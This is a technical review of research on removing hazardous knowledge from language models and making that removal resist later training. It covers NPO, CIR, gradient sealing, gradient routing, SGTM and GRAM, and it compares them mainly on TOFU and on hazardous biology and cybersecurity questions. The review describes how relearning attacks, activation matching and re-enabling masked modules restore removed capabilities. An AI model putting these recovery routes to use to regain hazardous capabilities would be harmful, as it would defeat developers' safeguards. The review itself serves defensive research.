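In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) examined the line between an unlearned model and one retrained without the forget data. In language models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, most unlearning methods produced models with no smooth path to the retrained one on the measures of forgetting, even when the two models were about equally useful. The exception was negative preference optimisation (NPO). Cheng and Amiri conclude that approximate unlearning mostly works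 through different internal mechanisms from retraining.

A smooth path connecting a model to a retrained one doesn't seem to guarantee durable forgetting, though. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used NPO to lower Llama-3.1-8B's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 23.9%. Fine-tuning on other questions from the same set returned it to 57.1%. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is loose.

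Cheng and Amiri also tested models along the line between the original weights and the unlearned ones. For much of the way, the models behaved almost like the original. Further along, they stopped reproducing the forbidden text word for word, and only later did they lose the underlying knowledge. A tester who checks only for verbatim copying could therefore pass a model that still has the knowledge.

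Averaging model weights may slow relearning. Cheng and Amiri took two models unlearned with NPO, found a curve of good models between them in weight space, and averaged the weights of five points on it. When they fine-tuned the averaged model and an ordinary NPO model on general Wikipedia text, the averaged model regained less of the removed knowledge. This is a mild test, and there is no evidence that the averaged model would withstand training on related facts.

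### Noise, distance and random zeros

Siddiqui and colleagues turned their observation into two simple methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding the model for moving away from its original weights. Here is how the noise method compares with catastrophic forgetting, the fine-tuning with weight decay, on the atypical pictures:

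| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After fine-tuning on retain data | Test accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Noise | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

One epoch with noise achieves what weight decay barely achieves in 100, which took nearly as long as training the original network. But noise also lowers test accuracy to around 90%, compared with nearly 94% for the barely changed model in the first row, so the network makes over 50% more mistakes. Across all the methods tested, the most resistant ones had the lowest test accuracy. Even with the noise method, accuracy on the forgotten pictures gradually rose to about 60%, above that of the reference model.

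On Imagenette, which has larger pictures, fine-tuning on retain data left the reference model at 63.5% on the forget set, SCRUB at 93.4%, noise at 78.9% and the distance method at 73.9%. The distance method's result is strange because it scored 84.4% before the fine-tuning, so it had hardly forgotten the pictures. On the larger ResNet-34, with settings copied from ResNet-18, the distance method stopped resisting relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to the settings, which is plausible, but a method that needs retuning for each network is less useful to someone without a reference model to tune it against.

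They also tried zeroing with Weight Dropout, which sets a random 20% of the weights to zero and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Although this moves the weights far, by about $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45%, of their norm, they count it among the baselines that noise and the distance method beat. They plot its recovery but don't give a figure. They don't mention a mask to hold the zeroed weights at zero, so most of them could regrow during the fine-tuning. The method is closer to another kind of noise than to deletion, because it doesn't target the forget set.

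### Forgetting that disturbs little else

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, give nearly the opposite advice. They made 50 unlearning runs on hazardous questions and followed each with the same fine-tuning on other questions. In each run, they recorded the accuracy when the retain loss rose 0.1% above its starting value, then continued unlearning. Fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy lost after that point, but little or none of the accuracy lost before it.

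Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so it fits these runs by construction. Another model or forget set may need a different one. They suggest that the threshold explains why Deeb and Roger recovered so much after allowing a 5% drop on the retain set. Deeb and Roger's limit applied to accuracy rather than loss, so the two limits aren't directly comparable, but theirs was probably much looser.

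Their explanation is that unlearning one fact also damages knowledge it shares with others. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways, such as forgetting the fact itself or forgetting what "capital" means. In a small Llama model, the update that unlearned Paris also unlearned Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Fine-tuning on *other* facts then repairs the shared knowledge, which also brings back Paris.

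Their method, CIR, tries to leave the shared part alone. For one token, the usual update to a weight matrix is the product of the incoming activation $a$ and the gradient $g$ at the matrix's output. If the activations for France and Spain are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), an update computed from the first affects Spain almost as much as France, in the ratio of 100 to 101. Without the common first number, the update comes from (0, 1, 0) and doesn't touch Spain. CIR finds such common directions with principal component analysis and subtracts them from both $a$ and $g$:

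$$a_{\text{pure}}=a-\sum_{k=0}^{K}(a\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

where $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and the other $v_k$ are the main directions of variation. Sondej and Yang remove 24 of these from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They update only the feed-forward layers, with a loss that pushes each layer's output on the forget set towards being perpendicular to its original output.

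Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 epochs of fine-tuning on related facts. They report that, measured after this relearning, CIR reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity, even though they let the competing methods do 30 times as much damage. The ratios are large because the competing methods barely reduced accuracy at all. The absolute scores from Xiao and colleagues' rerun, given below, are more informative. When Sondej and Yang let CIR raise the loss by up to 1%, it produced very little additional lasting forgetting on cybersecurity.

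Some of the remaining recovery may have come from the model learning to pick long answers rather than regaining knowledge. Among the cybersecurity questions on which fine-tuning raised accuracy, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The two results conflict if both are taken as universal rules. Weight Distortion lowered test accuracy by about four points, far more than a 0.1% limit would allow, and much of the forgetting it caused survived further training. But the experiments have little in common. One used small image classifiers that had memorised unusual pictures, and tested them with ten epochs of training on retained data. The other used a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested whether facts returned after 100 epochs of training on neighbouring facts.

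They also measured different things. A model can move a long way through weight space without its retain loss changing much, provided that it moves in directions to which the loss is insensitive. What follows is an interpretation, which neither group tested. Near a minimum of the retain loss, moving the weights by $\Delta_i$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\Delta_i^2$$

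and each step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining displacement by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. Compare a steep direction, with a curvature of 1, and a flat one, with a curvature of 0.001. A move of 0.1 along the first raises the loss by 0.005, and so does a move of about 3.2 along the second. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, fine-tuning has undone practically all of the steep move and 1% of the flat one.

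On this reading, both methods leave the weights changed along flat directions. CIR avoids the steep directions from the start. Xiao and colleagues derive this under the assumption that CIR's common directions are also those with the highest curvature. Noise moves the weights in every direction, then the repair on the retain set reverses the movement in steep directions and leaves the other changes in place. A large distance from the original weights after the repair would then suggest that the model has moved far in directions that fine-tuning can't easily reverse.

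This could fail in two ways. First, the curvature depends on the training data, so someone who fine-tunes on the removed capability faces a different loss, which may be steep in the directions that were flat before. Second, the forgotten material has to depend on flat directions. That seems likely for one odd aeroplane or an isolated fact, but much less likely for writing code, which shares so much with other abilities that a 0.1% budget might run out before the model forgot anything useful. Sondej and Yang make a similar point about tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations are common in ordinary text.

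An easy way to check part of this would be to measure weight distance and retain loss for the same unlearned models and see which better predicts recovery.

### Changing the minor components

Xiao and colleagues looked at directions in the activations instead of the weights. They applied principal component analysis to the feed-forward outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set, and found that a few dominant components carried most of the variation. Unlearning changed mostly these, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. The minor components changed less but recovered less too. A simplified model of training gives the recovered part of component $k$ after $T$ steps as

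$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance and $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered 90%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered about 2%.

Their method therefore takes the dominant components out of the loss. Let $h$ be a layer's current output for a token and $h_o$ its original output, and let $P$ subtract the average direction and the main components, as in CIR. The loss on the forget set is

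$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{tokens}}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{P(h)\cdot P(h_o)}{\lVert P(h_o)\rVert^2}\right)\right]$$

For each token, the fraction starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the remaining output is perpendicular to the original output. A second loss keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values.

The table gives accuracy on hazardous questions, where guessing scores 25%. Each run starts from the loss that Sondej and Yang use, without $P$, and adds one or more of the methods. Sharpness-aware training is meant to produce weights that can change slightly without undoing the forgetting.

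| Added methods | Cybersecurity: after unlearning | After relearning | Biology: after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | | 64.0% | |
| None | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| CIR and minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| CIR and sharpness-aware | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |

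CIR accounts for most of the resistance to relearning. It also keeps general knowledge almost intact. In the cybersecurity run, the model scored 65.0% on a broad exam, compared with 65.1% for the original. But keeping the rise in loss on Wikipedia text to 0.1% evidently didn't make the forgetting permanent, since relearning raised the cybersecurity score by 17 points.

The minor-components loss achieves little by itself but adds a few points on top of CIR. This gain is uncertain because only a fifth of the questions were held out, about 41 of 203 for cybersecurity and 29 of 144 for biology, so a single question is worth 2.4 or 3.4 points. However, the gain also appeared when Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten the same amount (38.9% against 32.6% after relearning on cybersecurity), and it mostly held on two other language models. Removing random directions instead of the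 dominant ones gave no such gain.

As in Sondej and Yang's test, relearning lasted 100 epochs on the other four fifths of the questions, and the reported figure is the highest smoothed score during relearning. Xiao and colleagues also tested recovery by someone who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to match its activations. This brought the cybersecurity score to 35.8% after CIR alone and 28.7% with the minor-components loss added. They did not test quantisation or jailbreaks. The number of components removed can also matter. On biology, removing two left a score of 36.7% after relearning, worse than CIR alone, while removing four left 24.3%.

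### Training against simulated relearning

At each step, sharpness-aware training (SAM) finds the small change to the weights that would most undo the forgetting, then trains the model to forget even after that change. Relearning would then have to change the weights more before the knowledge returns. Xiao and colleagues call SAM's benefits limited and inconsistent, and most of their results support this. Adding it to NPO left cybersecurity accuracy after relearning at 57.7%, no better than NPO alone. However, combining SAM with CIR gave the best cybersecurity score in the comparison, 28.5%. On biology, the same combination did slightly worse than CIR alone.

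SAM's results with this loss but without CIR are hard to judge because the published rows for cybersecurity and for dates of historical events are identical in all five columns. At least one row is probably a copying error.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) uses meta-learning, which means training a model to respond in a desired way to later training. It starts from a model that has already undergone unlearning. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, and an outer loop adjusts the released weights so that the copy's predictions on the forget set stay as uncertain as possible after that fine-tuning. Computing exactly how the released weights affect the fine-tuned copy would take a great deal of computation, so TAR uses a first-order approximation. A further term keeps the activations close to those of the starting model, since otherwise the easiest way to meet the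 objective would be to ruin the model.

Siddiqui and colleagues describe TAR as successful in language models, but when they applied it on top of SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Weight Distortion in image classifiers, it added no resistance to relearning in the usual ten-epoch test. It also took about nine hours per model, compared with two and a half for the other methods. Adding Weight Dist Reg to SCRUB and Circuit Breakers helped substantially. A likely weakness of any method that rehearses attacks is that it prepares the model for the attacks in its inner loop, while a real recipient may use a different learning rate, other data or many more steps.

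### Sealing the gates

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, target the gradients directly. Their opening example, which also applies to zeroed neurons, is a neuron with one read-in weight $u$ and a write-out weight of zero. Its output is zero whatever $u$ is, but for an input of 1 the first training step changes the output in proportion to $u^2$. One factor of $u$ comes from the gradient on the write-out weight and the other from the activation that this weight multiplies. Shrinking $u$ to a tenth therefore makes the first step change the output by a hundredth as much, even though both neurons output zero before that step.

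In a gated layer, all three gradients contain either $f(p\cdot x)$ or $f'(p\cdot x)$, where $p$ is the gate vector and $f$ is SiLU. Both are close to zero when $p\cdot x$ is very negative. The slope of SiLU is 0.5 at 0, but its magnitude is about 0.05 at −4 and 0.001 at −9. Gradient sealing makes $p\cdot x$ very negative for selected gates on forbidden inputs.

To choose the gates, Li and colleagues briefly train a throwaway copy of the model on some forbidden material and note which gates open further. In the settings they list, they take 5% of the gates in each of two or four layers. They then go back to the original weights and minimise

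$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}}+\lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u-\tau)^2\big]+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $u$ is now the input to a selected gate, $\tau$ is a threshold such as −4, and the first and last terms are an ordinary unlearning loss and an ordinary retain loss. A gate below the threshold adds nothing to the middle term.

The main test asks whether a model can learn facts it has never seen. Li and colleagues trained models without 20 of the TOFU authors, sealed them, and fine-tuned them for ten epochs on 200 questions about those authors. The score is extraction strength, the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts correctly token by token. These are the values after five epochs:

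| Model | No defence | Sealed with other questions about the same authors | Sealed with the same questions | NPO with the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 21.8% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 45.1% | 66.7% |

The second and third columns differ greatly. When the defender doesn't know which questions the recipient will use, sealing slows learning a little in three of these models and not at all in Qwen3.5-9B. When the defender has the same questions, sealing looks strong, but so does plain NPO on every model except the largest Qwen.

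Li and colleagues also report the highest extraction strength that a model reaches while keeping at least 90% of its general usefulness. Sealing with other questions lowers this figure from 50.1% to 27.9% on Llama-3.2-1B but raises it from 53.7% to 86.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. The measure excludes any checkpoint below the 90% threshold, so a defence can look worse simply because the model stays useful for longer during the attack.

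They also sealed Zephyr-7B, which already knew hazardous biology. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on biology documents, the undefended model scored 65.4% and the sealed model scored 34.1%. But a model treated with RMU, which Deeb and Roger could almost completely reverse, scored 34.8% in the same test. Because the test ran for at most 150 steps and didn't break RMU, it provides little evidence about sealing.

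Sealing also wears off. In Qwen3.5-2B, it lowered the average slope of the selected gates on forbidden questions from 0.40 to 0.31, and ten epochs of fine-tuning raised it to 0.37. The sealed model had a lower extraction strength than the others at every epoch, but it also started lower and gained 2.0 points over the run, compared with 0.8 for NPO with SAM. Li and colleagues concede that this doesn't show slower learning. The undefended model gained only 0.9 points in that test, so there was hardly any learning to slow down. Every result comes from a single run.

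An engineer could go further and delete the gates that changed most in the throwaway copy. One of Li and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggests how much that might achieve. They kept the 10% of gates per layer that had changed most in such a copy working, but blocked all training of those units. Qwen3.5-2B still made about three quarters of its usual progress on the new facts, using the other 90%.

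## Training a capability into parameters that can be deleted

Removing a capability from a finished model depends on finding the neurons behind it, which nobody can do reliably. A developer who has not yet trained the model can instead pick some neurons, train the capability mostly into those, and delete them at the end. This requires controlling which parameters learn from which text.

### Gradient routing

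Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by numbers that depend on the training example. Let $\alpha^i_{vu}$ be the multiplier that example $i$ has on the connection from a value $v$ to a later value $u$. The routed gradient, marked with a tilde, is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha^{i}_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

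where $u$ runs over the values computed directly from $v$. If every multiplier is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A multiplier of 0 stops the example from teaching anything through that connection. The model's output for the example doesn't change.

Masking gradients takes one line of code per layer, which replaces an activation $a$ with $m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$, where $\mathrm{stop}$ returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The result equals $a$ for any $m$, but the gradient is multiplied by $m$.

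Cloud and colleagues used this to remove a topic from a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the data. They added new neurons to some layers before training. They lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected words in the forget stories, so that training on those words mainly updated the new neurons. Afterwards they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

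When every forget story was labelled, gradient routing was not especially effective. A model that had never trained on the forget set resisted retraining on 64 forget stories best, and gradient routing matched the unlearning method RMU only after the researchers corrected for its general loss of quality. When some forget stories were unlabelled and trained on as ordinary stories, gradient routing beat even the model trained on filtered data, both before and after retraining, though it had a higher loss on the stories it was meant to keep.

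They also tried a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, among them "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Removing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the removal was not selective at first. The difference appeared only after 32 steps of repair on web text and 20 steps of relearning on two biology documents, which is a very mild relearning test. The loss was then 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

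### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It works in four steps.

1. Set aside a few neurons and attention heads in every layer as dedicated weights. In their largest model these were 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 heads per layer, which comes to about 4.2 million of its 254 million parameters. The rest are shared weights.
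2. Sort the training data into forget examples, retain examples, and examples without a reliable label.
3. Train the model from scratch, treating the three kinds of data differently, as in the table below.
4. Set all the dedicated weights to zero.

| Training data | Running the model | Gradients | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | All weights active | Set to zero for the shared weights | Dedicated weights |
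| Unlabelled | All weights active | Normal | Both |
| Labelled retain | Dedicated weights masked to zero | Normal | Shared weights |

The masking in the last row trains the shared weights to work without the dedicated ones, so zeroing the dedicated weights at the end should be much less destructive than the removal in the virology experiment.

SGTM also blocks gradients in a different place from Cloud and colleagues, who block them at the activations. For a neuron with activation $f(z)$, blocking there stops the read-in weights from learning. But the gradient on the write-out weights is $f(z)\,\delta$, which doesn't pass through the blocked point, so the shared write-out weights can still learn from forget examples. Blocking at the activations also cuts off part of the signal to earlier layers, which disturbs their training. SGTM computes all gradients normally and then discards those for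 the shared weights, much as Boglioni and colleagues did to plant facts in known places.

Roland and colleagues build on SGTM and keep its separate optimiser for each set of parameters. When a set is frozen, its optimiser can skip the update step, so left-over momentum can't change those parameters.

### Absorption and leakage

The best reason to train labelled forget data into dedicated weights, rather than leave it out of training, is that labels are never complete. Biology turns up in articles about farming, for example, and if a filter misses those articles, the model learns from them like any other text. In a routed model, the dedicated weights can take up much of what the model learns from unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that the labelled examples first build useful features in the dedicated neurons, which then also help to predict similar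 unlabelled examples. This would lower the error on those examples and leave the shared weights less to learn.

A model with two weights makes this concrete. Let the output on forget examples be $r+d$, where $r$ is a shared weight and $d$ a dedicated one. Both start at 0 and the right answer is 1. Labelled examples move only $d$, while unlabelled ones move both equally. If a share $p$ of the examples has labels, then $r$ moves $1-p$ for every 1 that $d$ moves, and training ends at

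$$r=\frac{1-p}{2-p},\qquad d=\frac{1}{2-p}$$

With half the examples labelled, $r$ ends at ⅓, and only that remains after zeroing $d$. Filtering discards the labelled examples and has no $d$, so training on the unlabelled ones eventually raises $r$ to 1.

This toy model leaves out two opposing effects. A real model has far more shared weights than dedicated ones, which should draw more of the learning into the shared weights. But shared weights also keep changing as the model trains on other text, which gradually removes what they learned from forget examples. Each time $r$ falls, training closes the gap by moving $d$ further than $r$. If this continues for long enough, $r$ falls to 0 and $d$ reaches 1.

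Absorption can extend well beyond the labelled data. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the vector that passes between layers. Other tokens, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that entry, though nobody had routed them. The effect didn't appear in DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of data its own module. DEMix uses only one module per layer for a given text, so a module trained on labelled forget data is never used on an unlabelled example.

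Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past the dedicated weights. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories. For comparison, they trained standard models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. Leakage is then

$$\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give a standard model the same loss on Spanish}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

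In the model with 64 million parameters, 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After the zeroing, its loss on Spanish matched that of a standard model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens, and this percentage is the leakage. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. Smaller models leaked more, down to the smallest with 8 million parameters, even though they had the same number of dedicated neurons per layer and these made up a larger share of the model.

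These figures may be too low. Zeroing can make a model assign very small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model has forgotten little. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main results by training one adjustment per token, but not when they measure leakage. Spanish is also an easy case, because it shares few words with English.

To test whether absorption was occurring, they ran unlabelled test stories through a trained model and compared gradient sizes relative to weight sizes. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the dedicated weights, and English stories produced larger ones in the shared weights. But the shared weights' gradients were almost as large for Spanish as for English, so gradient size explains only part of the low leakage.

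### How fast biology came back

The more realistic test used the 254-million-parameter model, trained on English Wikipedia. The forget set consisted of the articles that Wikipedia's classifier labels as biology, which make up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with RMU and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

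They then fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. Each step included about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Method | Steps to baseline loss | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

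The SGTM model took seven times as long to relearn biology as the RMU model, but RMU is a weak baseline, since Deeb and Roger could reverse it almost completely. The comparison with the weak filter matters more, because that model had never trained on a labelled biology article and is the closest here to a reference model. The SGTM model had trained on those articles, yet it relearned no faster. It needed 92 million tokens, about two thirds of all the biology in the dataset, so it was much closer to learning the subject again than to recovering knowledge it still held. The difference between 325 and 350 steps is too small to rank SGTM above the weak filter.

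The SGTM model was slightly worse on general topics than the filtered models, which could have slowed its relearning. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from steps 8,500 and 8,000 of about 9,700, whose loss on general topics was as high as SGTM's or a little higher. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, although its loss on biology fell faster at first, before the two curves met. Some of the biology was probably only suppressed and came back easily, while the rest had to be learned.

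Each method's compute penalty is the share of the baseline's training compute that could have been saved while still reaching the same loss.

| Type of article | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general topics as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models have negative penalties because the compute saved by skipping biology went to training on other articles. The penalty is much larger in the middle row, where SGTM left the model only as good at neighbouring sciences as a baseline with 38% less training. That row is the most relevant to a developer who wants to remove virology and keep medicine.

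All of these results are losses on text. The models were too small to get meaningful scores on exams about hazardous knowledge, so it isn't clear what a given loss would mean for someone trying to use the model. Shilov and colleagues checked that the higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens instead of coming from a few extreme ones.

### Takeover or regrowth

SGTM zeroes the read-in weights, biases and write-out weights of every dedicated neuron, and the query, key, value and output weights of every dedicated head. Neurons and heads zeroed this way normally get no gradient, so the Wikipedia test should have measured only takeover, and deleting the dedicated neurons and heads would have given the same result.

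That conclusion depends on the activation function and on whether fine-tuning began with a new optimiser, neither of which the paper specifies. The usual activation functions, ReLU and GELU, both keep such neurons at zero, but left-over momentum in the optimiser could have let some of the weights regrow over 350 steps. Zeroing the dedicated weights again after the fine-tuning would show whether any of the biology depended on them.

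The result doesn't hold for every version of SGTM. The standard version is already poor at biology before the zeroing, with a compute penalty of 85%, so it is of little use to a developer who also wants to give trusted users a model with the capability intact. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried a looser version with 256 dedicated neurons per layer, in which forget examples could also update the embeddings and all the write-out weights of the feed-forward layers. Its compute penalty on biology was 30% before the zeroing and 88% after.

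In the looser version, however, the write-out weights count as shared, so the final step zeroes only the dedicated neurons' read-in weights. With GELU, these would start to regrow at the first step of fine-tuning. There is no relearning test for this version, and it would probably do worse than the standard one. A developer could avoid the problem by removing the dedicated neurons entirely instead of zeroing them.

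### GRAM and its removable modules

Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is built for developers who want several versions of one model. It adds small modules to each feed-forward layer, one for every capability that may have to go. For an input $h$, the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h)+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where $E_1$ is the ordinary feed-forward layer, called the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0.

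When the model trains on virology text, both the shared weights and the virology module are active. Training always updates the module, but it updates the shared weights only with a probability the developer sets. On general text, training always updates the shared weights and occasionally switches on a random module and updates it too, so that the model learns to work with or without modules.

The first probability controls the trade-off between separation and quality. Roland and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in a small model trained on children's stories. The compute ratio on removed topics, which is 1 for a model as good as the baseline, rose from 0.69 to 0.89 before relearning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after. But the ratio on kept topics also rose, from 0.88 to 1.04. They chose 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for their larger models. At 0.5, the shared weights learn from half the text on dangerous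 subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simpler case in which the shared weights stay frozen during training on such text.

The table gives the compute ratios for the stories. Relearning lasted only 75 steps, on 128 sequences from each removed topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

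| Method | Ordinary stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Relearning raised GRAM and filtering by 0.09 each, so GRAM's model recovered no more than the filtered model, which had never seen the removed topics. MaxEnt's model returned nearly to the baseline. DEMix looks the most resistant only because its models performed poorly on everything.

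Next, they trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For the relearning test, they trained on 512 sequences from each removed domain for up to 200 epochs. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, and relearning again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. A module whose $m_i$ stays at 0 gets no gradient, so whatever GRAM's models recovered came from takeover.

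They repeated the comparison with filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. Larger models with a domain removed fell further behind their baselines and recovered less in the test. Part of that trend comes from the test itself, because the 512 sequences equal about 22% of a domain's training data for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. The ratios are also relative to a baseline of the same size. In absolute terms, the bigger models are still better at the removed capabilities than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues point out in their blog post.

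The two largest sizes had one run each, and one of the results at 5 billion parameters is an anomaly. Large training runs usually add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In GRAM, those batches may be meant for different modules, and adding them up mixes gradients from general text into a module that should learn only virology. For the largest model, the researchers kept the gradients apart but forgot to lower a setting that had compensated for the mixing. As a result, the model was better than they intended at virology, the domain it was meant to keep. At 200 million parameters, keeping the gradients apart raised the ratio on the kept domain from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed the ratios on the removed domains.

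### Switching a module off is masking

Roland and colleagues also replaced a module's 0 or 1 with a number $t$ between them. As $t$ went from 0 to 1, the capability rose steadily to about the baseline's level, reaching 0.98 for virology, while performance on general text stayed the same.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. With four modules, one training run allows 16 combinations. But a module with $t=0$ is only masked, so anyone who has the file can set $t$ back to 1, and the relearning results don't apply to that case. Before an open release, the developer has to delete the module from every layer. This is simple because each module is a separate block of neurons, and deleting it doesn't change the core's shape.

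### Removable adapters

A simpler design came close to GRAM in most of these tests. The developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each sensitive domain on a mixture of that domain and general text. Discarding an adapter restores the frozen model exactly. If the labels are right, the frozen model never saw the forget data, so it is a filtered model and resists relearning as well as any other. The developer must keep the adapters separate, since merging one into the frozen weights mixes the two.

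Adapters can hold less knowledge, and Roland and colleagues warn that 40 million tokens per domain is little enough data to suit them. Switching on all four adapters at once also lowered performance in every domain, whereas GRAM's virology module worked as well alongside the other three as alone. The researchers then trained LoRA-shaped modules by GRAM's rules, and small feed-forward modules the way they had trained the adapters. The results depended almost entirely on the training procedure, not on the shape of the module.

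GRAM and the adapters save compute mainly when a developer wants several versions of a model. Filtering needs five training runs to produce five versions, while either design needs about as much compute as one run. A developer who wants only a single model without virology saves nothing, since one filtered run takes no more compute. In that case, the reason to use routing is the quality of the labels.

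### When half the labels are missing

To test this, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapters treated the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained its core and all four modules on it together. On the removed domains, the compute ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the other two.

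To get this result, GRAM needed modules about an eighth of their normal width relative to the core. The 0.60 score was also measured before any relearning. Absorption could leave fragments of a capability in the shared weights that do little to reduce the loss but make relearning faster, so a relearning test would be most informative in this setting.

The labels were also missing at random, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous chemistry in an old patent. If a module never trains on anything like that text, it may lack the features to absorb it. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

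Wrong labels may do more harm than missing ones. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a related method that gives each repeated text its own set of neurons, so that memorised passages collect there. The method relies on using the same neurons every time the text appears. When half of the repetitions used the wrong neurons, it isolated the passages less well.

### A set of neurons for every article

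Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan extend that method to remove single documents in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer has 500 neurons that are always on and 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determines which 100 sinks are on while the model trains on that article.

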